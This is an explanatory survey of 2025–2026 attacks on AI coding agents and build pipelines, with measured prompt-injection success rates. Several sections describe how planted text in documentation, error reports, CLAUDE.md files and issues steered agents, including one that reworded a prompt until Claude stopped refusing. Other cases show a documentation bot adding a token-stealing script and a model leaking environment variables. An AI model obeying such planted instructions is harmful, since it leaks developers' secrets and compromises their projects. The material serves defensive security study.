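AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from executing, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says that the payload executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* reconciles the two accounts, saying that the code ran when the extension started but the error prevented it from successfully calling the agent. This is consistent with an Amazon spokesperson's statement to Fortune (2025) that the attack had affected no customer resources.

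Amazon's customers were therefore lucky, because none of Amazon's controls stopped the prompt before the release. A more careful intruder would have gotten the prompt to the model, and the failed attack doesn't show whether the agent would have followed it.

AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0. It told users to remove the old version, including any copies built from it, because it still contained the inactive code. AWS also made it harder to read credentials from CodeBuild's memory, but it still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. That advice probably matters more than the patch, because a build can access anything its environment can.

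### Nx, where malware asked AI tools to find secrets

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 an intruder published 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages on npm. The packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them and tried to use any AI tools they found there. Security researchers call the attack "s1ngularity", after the name the malware gave the repositories where it put the stolen data.

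The intruder got in through an ordinary script injection. An Nx workflow pasted the title of a pull request into a shell command, which ran with the repository's permissions even when an outsider had opened the pull request. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident, that the workflow's GitHub token could also write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older ones, such as Nx's, unchanged. The intruder could use that token to start the publishing workflow with altered code and take the npm token from it.

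Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flaw to the afternoon of 21 August. Adnan Khan, who later found the weakness at Cline, posted about it on Twitter roughly six hours after that. Nx tried to undo the change that introduced it the next day, but the vulnerable workflow remained accessible, and the intruder used it on 24 August.

When someone installed one of the packages, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys and other credentials. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran any it found with approval prompts switched off and an instruction to list files likely to contain secrets. The script uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

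This differs from indirect prompt injection because the malware was already running with the user's permissions and instructed the model directly. Approval settings did not protect the user, since the malware could choose them. The malware could already read anything the agent could, so the agent gave the attacker no new access, though at best it made searching more flexible.

The search usually failed. GitGuardian found an AI tool on about a third of the compromised systems it examined, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found one on about half of those in its sample. GitGuardian (2025) reports that the malware tried to use such a tool on 366 systems and obtained the list of files on only 95 (26%). Wiz reports that the AI search extracted data in under a quarter of cases.

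GitGuardian emphasises refusals and suggests that they may work as an unintended security control, but in Wiz's breakdown they explain only some of the failures. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because it could not access files outside its project folder. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit or had not finished setting up the tool. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

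The intruder changed the prompt several times during the attack. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) obtained 11 of the 19 payloads, identified four versions of the prompt and ran them on a Mac.

| Version of the prompt | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First, which openly asked for wallets and keys | Refused every time | Complied every time |
| Second, reworded with a pretext | Complied, listing 181,071 files | Found nothing at first, then listed about 408,000 files |
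| Third | Produced a list in 2 of 10 repeat runs | Failed every time |
| Fourth | Complied, listing 89 files | Created the requested file in 2 of 5 repeat runs |

Most of the listed files were probably ordinary text, so the large file counts don't mean the attackers got many secrets. The inconsistency in refusals is more informative than the counts. Wiz associates the second version with more refusals, while McCarty saw Claude comply with it. McCarty made only a few runs, on one machine, about two weeks after the attack, and the tools may have changed by then, so neither result gives a reliable refusal rate.

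Most of the damage came from the ordinary script and from the intruder then using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which also exposed the secrets inside them.

| Phase | Wiz's count | GitGuardian's count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages, 26–27 August | Over 1,700 users and over 2,000 verified secrets | 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, about half of them still valid |
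| Private repositories made public, from 28 August | At least 480 accounts and over 6,700 repositories | 10,767 repositories containing 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid |
| Further publication, from 31 August | Over 500 repositories from one organisation | No figure |

The two companies detected different sets of repositories, so their totals don't match. Besides the credentials it collected directly, the malware took about 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in them. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, Wiz concludes that the attackers would have done better without AI and may have used it for the novelty.

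Revoking the leaked tokens sooner would probably have prevented much of the second phase. GitHub deleted the public repositories within hours, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day later. By the evening of 30 August, GitHub had revoked tokens in bulk, which cut the share to roughly 5%. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known they were affected.

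The malicious packages were available for four hours. Nx knew that they had not come from its pipeline because they lacked a provenance attestation, but npm installed them anyway, as later happened at Cline. Nx replaced its permanent npm token with trusted publishing. It now requires a person to approve every release, and it requires approval before an outside contributor's code can run in its pipeline. Strumpflohner says the critical mistake was allowing anyone who got into the repository to publish to npm. That seems right, because fixing only the pull request title flaw would have left the next intruder able to publish too.

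### Friendly Fire

Having an agent inspect a package before anyone uses it is a sensible response to supply chain attacks, but the inspection can itself trigger an attack. In a 2026 demonstration called "Friendly Fire" by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, agents asked to test a library's security ran a malicious program that came with it.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and added a program and documentation that presented the program as part of the project's own security checks. Other files made the program look legitimate. Nothing in geopy's code called it, so a developer who only used the library would not have run it. The agent ran it because the documentation made it seem useful for the task.

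The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. It required no add-ons or special configuration files, but the user had to choose a mode in which a second model decides which commands need a person's approval. Anthropic calls this mode "auto mode" and OpenAI "auto-review". Users who must approve each command cannot leave a long task unattended, and both companies offer the mode as a safer alternative to letting the agent run everything.

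The researchers developed the attack against Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the supplied source code. Both still ran the program, failing to act on the relevant evidence they had found. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injections, neither found any.

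AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no count of attempts or failures. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work on all four models, but not how often it does. The researchers used one library and wrote the planted text themselves. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

Planted instructions have appeared in at least one real library. AI Now cites jqwik, a Java testing tool whose maintainer added text telling agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. The jqwik text was openly destructive, whereas Friendly Fire's documentation looked like a project's ordinary advice to contributors.

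AI Now told both companies about the attack, although their disclosure policies exclude attacks of this kind. It recommends that no agent read untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach a sensitive system. Taken literally, that rule would prohibit most current uses of coding agents, since almost any project includes documentation written by strangers. It is easier to defend for power stations and the other critical infrastructure that AI Now has in mind. AI Now also argues that sandboxes are not a sufficient answer because they have had flaws of their own. Particular sandboxes have, but the demonstration did not test one that kept every secret out of the agent's reach.

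### Error reports, pull requests and setup instructions

Friendly Fire put its attack text in a library's documentation. In June and July 2026, researchers disclosed several other places to put such text, all of them material that developers routinely ask an agent to read.

The widest test involved Sentry, a service that collects error reports from apps and websites. Visitors' browsers need to send these reports, so the key that permits it is public by design, and anyone can use it to submit a false report. Many developers connect Sentry to their coding agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools, and then ask the agent to fix the latest errors. Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that a false report could contain instructions formatted like Sentry's own advice, and called the attack "agentjacking".

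In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), Tenet Security counted 2,388 organisations whose keys would accept fake bug reports. More than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but it also confirmed that agents ran its instructions at real organisations, including a Fortune 500 company. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Some agents followed the planted instructions even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

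The 2,388 organisations were exposed, but they may not all have connected an agent to Sentry or let their agents run commands without approval. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether criminals have used the technique. Sentry told the researchers that it "technically" could not fix the problem at the root, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry added a content filter. Sentry's position is reasonable, because an error tracker, like a triage agent, has to accept text from strangers, so the harness is a more promising place for a fix.

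In August Tenet described a version of the attack that passes through a second AI agent. Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which reads error reports and suggests repairs. A false report could lead Seer to adopt a harmful repair as its own suggestion, and a coding agent that trusted Seer would then carry it out. Lisichkin's attack on Google's repository exploited the same kind of trust between agents. SecurityWeek also reports that Tenet used one AI agent to devise an attack on another in a controlled lab test.

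*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and running pipelines, could direct an agent to sensitive data. The text is hidden much as it was in Guan's attack on Copilot, and the agent, like GitLab Duo, acts with the permissions of the developer who asked about the pull request. Underhill reports that the existing protection against planted text covered only some of what the agent read. Researchers demonstrated this attack, but it was not seen in use.

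*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, describes an attack through a repository's setup instructions. The researchers asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent hit an error, read the suggested fix and applied it. The fix fetched a command from a server the researchers controlled and ran it, which gave them control of the machine with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two routine messages about setting up the project.

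The repository contained a script that downloaded text and ran it as a command. An attentive reviewer would consider that a serious warning sign, and a scanner could look for the pattern without knowing what the server would send. Hall and Engelbrecht nevertheless write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats the first claim. The final command was indeed not in the repository, and the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace there.

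A developer who followed the same instructions by hand would also have lost control of the machine. People have long installed software by running scripts they haven't read, so the risk predates agents. But agents are useful largely because they recover from errors without asking, and here that removed a point at which a person might have hesitated. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. That would help with short scripts, but an ordinary installation can involve hundreds of packages, and few people would read the full list. The researchers carried out the demonstration themselves and give no success rate.

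An attack can also start from a web page. Developer tools often run small services that accept connections only from the same computer, on the assumption that these connections are safe. In June, Microsoft described "AutoJack", in which a malicious page used a browsing agent to reach such a service in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. The service accepted the connection because the agent ran on the same computer. Microsoft found the flaw in its own research, and the maintainers fixed it before the vulnerable part appeared in any release on PyPI.

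## Attacks attempted on public repositories in 2026

Microsoft found AutoJack before it could affect a release, and most of the other attacks described so far were also researchers' demonstrations. The altered Cline release is the clearest exception, because the intruder probably got in by steering a model. The intruders at Amazon Q and Nx got in by other means and only then tried to use a model. Strangers made many more attempts on public repositories in 2026. Most of the known successes exploited ordinary workflow flaws and did not depend on steering a model.

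### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 20 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw*, StepSecurity's account of the campaign (Sharma, 2026), reports that the bot worked from a list of 47 kinds of workflow flaw. An alert on a security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), described the campaign as "active exploitation".

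The table combines Sharma's findings with those in *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. All three are engineers at Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets.

| Target | Weakness the attacker tried to use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Workflow ran a stranger's code | Code ran and sent out a token with write access |
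| Akri, a cloud software project | Workflow ran a stranger's code | Code ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Workflow ran a stranger's code | Attacker took over the repository |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Workflow pasted a branch name into a command | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Workflow pasted file names into a command | Code ran, but exposed no secrets |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Workflow pasted a branch name into a command | Attacker's command started but failed |
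| Ambient Code's platform | Model reviewer read a stranger's project instructions | Claude refused twice |
| Datadog Agent, its main monitoring program | Triage agent read a stranger's issues | Claude refused twice |

The flaws in the first six repositories predate coding agents. One GitHub trigger lifts the usual limits on pull requests from forks and runs the workflow with the repository's permissions, which is useful for jobs such as labelling outside contributions. The trigger becomes dangerous when the workflow also fetches and runs the contributor's code, as it did at awesome-go and Trivy. Akri's workflow did much the same whenever anyone left a certain comment. The other three flaws were script injections.

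The attacker hackerbot-claw made six attempts on the awesome-go repository in 18 hours, and only the last two worked. It stole a token that it could have used to change code and merge pull requests, but the repository remained intact.

Datadog's case shows how little time a defender has. The company uses a model to check pull requests for malicious code, and the model raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request. By then the workflow had tried to run the attacker's command. That command failed, but another pull request eighteen minutes later succeeded, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog merged a fix the same day.

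Rules that Datadog had set for all its repositories kept the damage small. Nobody could push directly to the main branch, and workflows could not create or approve pull requests. The workflow's token could write to the repository but could not change the main branch or the labels that mark releases.

### Four attempts to steer Claude

Less than two hours after breaking into the scanner's workflow, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in the Datadog Agent repository, where a triage agent ran on Claude. The issues contained instructions for the model to label every open issue, add the attacker to the file listing who reviews changes, and write a story about hackerbot-claw. The attacker evidently knew some of the workflow's defensive instructions, because the text included an instruction to ignore them. Claude identified both attempts and continued the triage.

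At Ambient Code, the attacker used a pull request to replace CLAUDE.md, the file from which Claude Code takes a project's instructions. The workflow fetched the attacker's version before it started the AI reviewer. The new file contained instructions to change the project's README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead posted a warning to the maintainers. It also refused when a second pull request presented the instructions as the project's review guidelines.

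Sharma undervalues the other defenses in concluding that Claude's detection was "the only defense that held". Ambient Code's allowlist let the model only read pull requests, list issues and post comments. A model that followed the attacker's instructions could therefore have posted the false approval but could not have changed the README. Datadog's repository rules also held, although the attacker had already run code.

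Two refusals by the model are too few to support the claim by Hamsen and colleagues that their triage workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection". They themselves cite an Anthropic estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. Datadog's better assurance is that, even if the model had obeyed, the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository.

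It is also uncertain how much of the campaign a model ran on its own. Sharma accepts the account's description of itself, while *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". An agent could have made the repeated revisions after failures, but so could a person with a few scripts.

### The stolen token at Trivy

Aqua Security's Trivy suffered by far the most damage. Its vulnerable workflow dated from October 2025. According to Snyk, a Boost Security tool had flagged it that November, three months before the attack. The workflow held a token for Aqua's automation account, which at least 33 workflows across the organisation used.

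The attacker used this token to make the repository private, put an empty one in its place and delete 178 releases, by InfoQ's (2026) count. The attacker also published a malicious Trivy extension for code editors. Snyk writes that the extension tried to abuse AI coding agents on the user's machine, as the Nx malware had done.

Researchers disagree about who stole the token. Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, whose code ran in the workflow 19 minutes before someone used the token to vandalise the README. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* instead points to an account called MegaGame10418, which had attacked the same pipeline a day earlier. In that version, hackerbot-claw used a token that was already stolen. Robert reports that Trivy's maintainers saw technical signs that one actor was behind both accounts, which would reconcile the two versions. The disagreement leaves it unclear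 whether the Trivy attack, the campaign's most impressive result, shows what the bot could achieve unaided.

On 19 March an attacker used Aqua's credentials to publish a Trivy release that stole keys from the machines it ran on. The attacker also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub action, which more than 10,000 workflows use. Homebrew, a package installer, picked up the bad release automatically, and its tests passed. Datadog attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

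Aqua Security (2026) traces the March attack to the February theft. Boost Security thinks Aqua probably never replaced the stolen token, but Snyk writes that Aqua began replacing its credentials after the first attack. Either way, the clean-up seems to have left an attacker with working access, as happened at Cline.

### A documentation bot that obeyed

In June 2026 Microsoft described some of the injection attempts that had prompted its research into Claude Code. In one, an attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue.

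Another attempt, on a fork of a major open-source documentation project, got further than any of hackerbot-claw's attempts to steer Claude. A bot tried to resolve each new issue, using tools to search and read files and open pull requests. The attacker asked for a change to a page, presented it as a feature for collecting diagnostic data, and told the bot exactly what to add. The bot made the change. If the page had been published, the addition would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the tokens that kept them logged in.

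Microsoft believes that the actor was using the fork to test which planted text worked before disclosing or exploiting it. A maintainer or automatic merging software still had to merge the change, and merging it in the fork would not have altered the original project. The injection therefore succeeded, but it did not lead to a successful attack on the documentation's readers.

Microsoft doesn't name the model behind the bot, so the bot's compliance doesn't contradict Claude's refusals. The requests were also very different, since Hackerbot-claw used its issues to openly order the model to abandon its instructions, while this request looked like the bot's normal work. The bot's tools also let a stranger without write access propose changes under the project's own automation.

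### Radware's campaign needed no model

The security company Radware found a campaign aimed at the shell while studying prompt injection on GitHub. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's reporting on it. On 1 September 2026 an attacker posted 77 issues, pull requests and comments within 43 minutes, and six more in the next two. These 83 posts went to 61 public repositories, including GitHub's documentation, the Brave browser and Trivy again.

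The posts came from 74 accounts. Many had genuine histories of development work, so Radware thinks someone probably hijacked them and suspects it was a single person.

Each of the 83 posts hid a shell command in an HTML comment. The attacker was trying script injection against any workflow that pastes a post's text into a command. The attack didn't rely on a model following instructions, so a model's refusal couldn't have stopped it, but the usual fix for script injection would have made every post harmless. Attackers also hide instructions for models in HTML comments, so hidden text in an issue is not by itself evidence of prompt injection.

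The hidden command was supposed to collect the runner's environment variables and send them to the attacker's server. Radware found evidence in the workflow logs that the command had run in two cases. It could not establish whether the attacker gained write access, changed any code or compromised software that people then installed. Owen found no account of what leaked in the two cases. Radware informed all the maintainers, and those of most repositories have closed or fixed the weakness, though Radware could not confirm this for every repository.

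The 83 posts led to only two executions, but posting takes almost no effort, and a single token can be enough to take over a project, as happened at Trivy. Other attackers have worked on a much larger scale. SafeDep's *prt-scan* describes a day-old account that submitted more than 256 pull requests on 3 April, each containing code to steal credentials. StepSecurity reports that on 18 May attackers added malicious workflows to over 5,500 repositories in six hours.

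In November, attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, as TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports. Their program for stealing secrets ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, or about 3%. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) puts the minimum at 1,806.

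Ordinary workflow flaws are still common enough to make such campaigns worthwhile. Datadog found that 38% of organisations had a workflow that was vulnerable to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. An attacker who can exploit one of these flaws has little reason to spend time manipulating a model.

### What the counts can show

Published totals for hackerbot-claw's activity differ, even though it acted in public. Sharma lists seven repositories and at least 12 pull requests. Cohen counts six projects and 14 pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues, who used GitHub's record of the account's activity, count nine repositories, 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments. Sharma's list leaves out the two issues aimed at Datadog's triage agent, so it omits half of the known attempts to steer a model.

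Reports differ on how many of the attacks succeeded. Sharma's article reports in different places that the attacker compromised or ran code in at least four, five or at least six of the seven targets, while Cohen confirms code execution in three. Some of these judgements rest on indirect evidence. Sharma inferred that the attacker's code had run at Microsoft and Datadog because a step that should have been almost instant paused for more than two minutes. Datadog later confirmed that the code had run in its repository and reported that the job had exposed no critical secrets, which only Datadog could know.

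An attempt usually leaves a public issue or pull request, but the theft of a token may leave nothing visible to outsiders. At Trivy, the workflow history disappeared from public view after the takeover. The March attacker also deleted the discussion where people were coordinating their response to the first incident. Boost Security points out that GitHub's public event data did not record the redirected version labels, so anyone counting attacks from that data would have missed one of the most serious steps.

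The public record may also make models look more resistant than they are. When Claude refused at Ambient Code, it posted a prominent warning on the pull request. A model that obeyed might leave only a routine-looking comment or code change. Attacks on private repositories and developers' own machines usually leave no public trace, whether they succeed or fail. We therefore can't use the 47 injection attempts that researchers counted on GitHub to estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

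Tests and attacks can also look the same. MegaGame10418 had tried its technique a month earlier on a public test repository belonging to New Relic. According to Boost Security's *MegaGame10418*, some evidence suggested that the account was reusing security training material, and some that it was deliberately preparing an attack. The account behind the Cline issue had also used a New Relic test repository, but this is only weak evidence that the accounts are connected, because both researchers and attackers use practice targets.

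Hackerbot-claw called itself a researcher, and its commit at Datadog was harmless. In Trivy's README, it claimed to have revoked the leaked token to protect the project. But whoever held that token went on to delete years of releases and publish a malicious extension, so the maintainers could not safely have trusted the claim.

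## How often coding agents follow planted instructions

Records of public attacks are too incomplete to give a success rate, so the best measurements come from experiments in which researchers plant the instructions themselves and watch what the agent does. Published rates range from 0% to 84%. Some of that variation arises because better models follow planted instructions less often, but much of it comes from differences in how researchers set up the tests.

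### Cursor and Copilot in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large test of two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers put 314 instructions into coding rule files, which developers often download to tell an editor how to write code for a project. Each instruction described an action from a public library of security tests, such as collecting files or creating a user account. The researchers then asked the editor to tidy up the project's code. Across five projects, Cursor followed 66.9% to 84.1% of the instructions when it was set to choose the model automatically.

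On one of the projects, the team also compared the editors with particular models.

| Editor | Automatic choice of model | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 83.4% | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | Not tested | 52.2% | 41.1% |

Claude followed planted instructions less often than Gemini in Cursor, but more often in Copilot. The success rate of an attack therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as GhostCommit also suggested.

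The conditions favoured the attacker. Both editors ran every command without asking, and editors are supposed to obey rule files, unlike issues written by strangers. An attack counted as a success even if the editor ran only part of the intended command, but when the team checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand, they found that about 90% of the successful attacks had done everything intended.

The test was easy on the editors in another respect, because Liu and colleagues ran each attack once and did not revise the ones that failed. In a side experiment with 20 instructions, changing the user's request made little difference, but removing parts of the text around the planted instruction cut the successes from 15 to one or none. If wording matters that much, an agent's resistance to one version of an attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

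### Fixed tests on newer agents

Tests published in autumn 2026 mostly found lower rates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a benchmark aimed mainly at agents like OpenClaw, also covered two coding agents. Ordinary planted text succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this test used 30 cases, as other parts of the benchmark did, the gap between the two agents is only two cases. Claude Code also completed 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 70% for Codex. An agent that gets less done has fewer chances to do something harmful, so its low attack success rate is weaker evidence that it resists planted instructions.

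Where the text is placed also seems to matter. When the attacker's instructions were in AGENTS.md, Codex carried out the attacker's later action in more than 60% of cases. That is close to the 2025 results for rule files. The likely reason in both cases is that the harness presents the file as the project's own guidance.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on a wider range of agent tasks. On average, a language model acting as judge classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check classified 15.4% that way. Neither figure is clearly right, because the rules can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected way, and the judge can count a run as compromised when the model only discussed the attack.

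In a more realistic test, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed 43 of the injection attempts that actual attackers had left on GitHub against five current models, with simulated tools and one response per attack. The attacks failed against four of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The fifth, a small and fast model, followed about one attack in five, mostly in the role of a triage agent. In one replay it contacted the attacker's address and printed the environment variables.

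The models sometimes handled the issue badly even when they did not follow the planted instructions. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16. An empty answer leaks no secrets, but it lets a stranger stop the triage. Haiku and Sonnet often did better, completing the legitimate task and pointing out the injection.

Forty-three attacks are also too few to establish a very low rate. A model that obeyed 5% of such attacks would still resist all 43 about one time in nine, and a model that obeyed 0.5% would do so about four times in five. The replay is good evidence that current models resist the crude attempts strangers have made so far, but a maintainer can't use it to determine whether the remaining risk is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

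### What the companies publish

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gives the most detail. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

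Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains, in coding, browsing and computer use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

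Progress has been uneven. VentureBeat notes that one Anthropic model did worse on the coding test than the older Opus 4.7, and credits the company with disclosing this in the card.

Anthropic also reports some results with and without its safeguards, the additional checks it runs around the model in its products. The clearest published comparison is for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop, which is harder to protect than coding. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the rate at the 200th attempt to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

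OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, updated in August 2026, cover direct and indirect attacks. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions that rank above the user's own, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Indirect attacks, which reach the model in text from a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect figures are the relevant ones for a triage agent, although they cover emails and web pages as well as code repositories.

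OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its rules, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles instructions that a stranger has planted in an issue.

Google has published more about its method than about its results. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes programs that repeatedly rewrite an attack to make it stronger. Google then measures how often the attack extracts private information across many conversations. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks and reports that their success rate fell significantly. Google claimed stronger resistance in the Gemini 3 launch materials but gave no number, according to VentureBeat.

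### Why the percentages can't go in one ranking

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its coding model GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of injections in a test made for Codex. The same month, Liu and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 84%. The results are compatible because the tests were very different. OpenAI's attacks included telling the model to abandon its task or print a certain word at the end, whereas Liu's team tried to get shell commands to run. An older model, codex-1, also scored 98% on OpenAI's test, which suggests that the test was too easy to distinguish the two models.

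VentureBeat gives another example of two numbers that aren't comparable, a robustness score of 0.963 for one model and an attack success rate of 31.5% for another. The robustness score measures resistance to known attacks in one setting. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded across 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted to what the model did. Subtracting the robustness score from one gives a failure rate of 3.7%, but because the tests differed, this doesn't show that the second model was more than eight times as vulnerable.

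Even two results from Gray Swan may not be comparable. Its figures for Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark of agents using tools, and those for Opus 5 from a separate benchmark of indirect injection. A comparison is fair when the same tester runs the same attacks on both models, with the same number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is much closer to that standard, so the roughly fivefold improvement is probably real. Readers can't tell from the published rates whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6.

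### Attackers who can revise their text

A fixed test measures whether a particular set of attack texts still works. Once the set is public, developers can train their models to resist it, perhaps without making them much harder to attack with other texts, which real attackers are free to use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied stronger, adaptive attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

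The experiments on AI code reviewers showed a similar gap between stock comments and text tailored to a particular code change. Google's researchers optimised their attacks for the same reason, writing that weak ones "do little to inform us" about how susceptible a system is.

People can also adapt their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, in tasks that included coding, using tools and operating a computer. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and meet set criteria for hiding it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648 in total). Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

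These rates could overstate or understate how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger posting an issue usually can't. But the concealment rule excluded attacks that did harm openly, even though an attacker can steal a token from a pipeline without hiding the theft. The rates also include every clumsy first try, so they reflect the average participant's skill as much as the best one's.

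Some of the competition's attacks transferred well between models, which may be its most worrying result. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who finds an attack that works on a resistant model may therefore be able to use it on several others. Friendly Fire also worked on other models without changes, which fits this pattern.

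### What half a percent means after 200 attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, 200 attempts give

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To keep the risk from 200 attempts below 1%, the rate for a single attempt would have to be about one in 20,000.

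The risk implied by a published rate therefore depends on what was counted. A figure like 0.41% is very reassuring if it is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts. But if it is the share of single attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would break 56% of scenarios.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reports, show how far the formula can be off.

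| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The main reason is probably that an average hides large differences between situations. If one of 200 projects has an agent that always obeys a certain text and the other 199 have agents that never do, the average rate is 0.5%. Someone who posts the text once to each project is certain to succeed at one of them, while someone who posts it 200 times to a single randomly chosen project has only a 0.5% chance of success.

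Attackers can therefore make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. If 10,000 repositories ran agents that followed planted instructions 0.5% of the time on average, an attacker who posted once to each could expect to succeed in 50 of them, whether or not the outcomes were independent. The November campaign against GitHub workflows reached six times that many repositories, although it didn't depend on agents.

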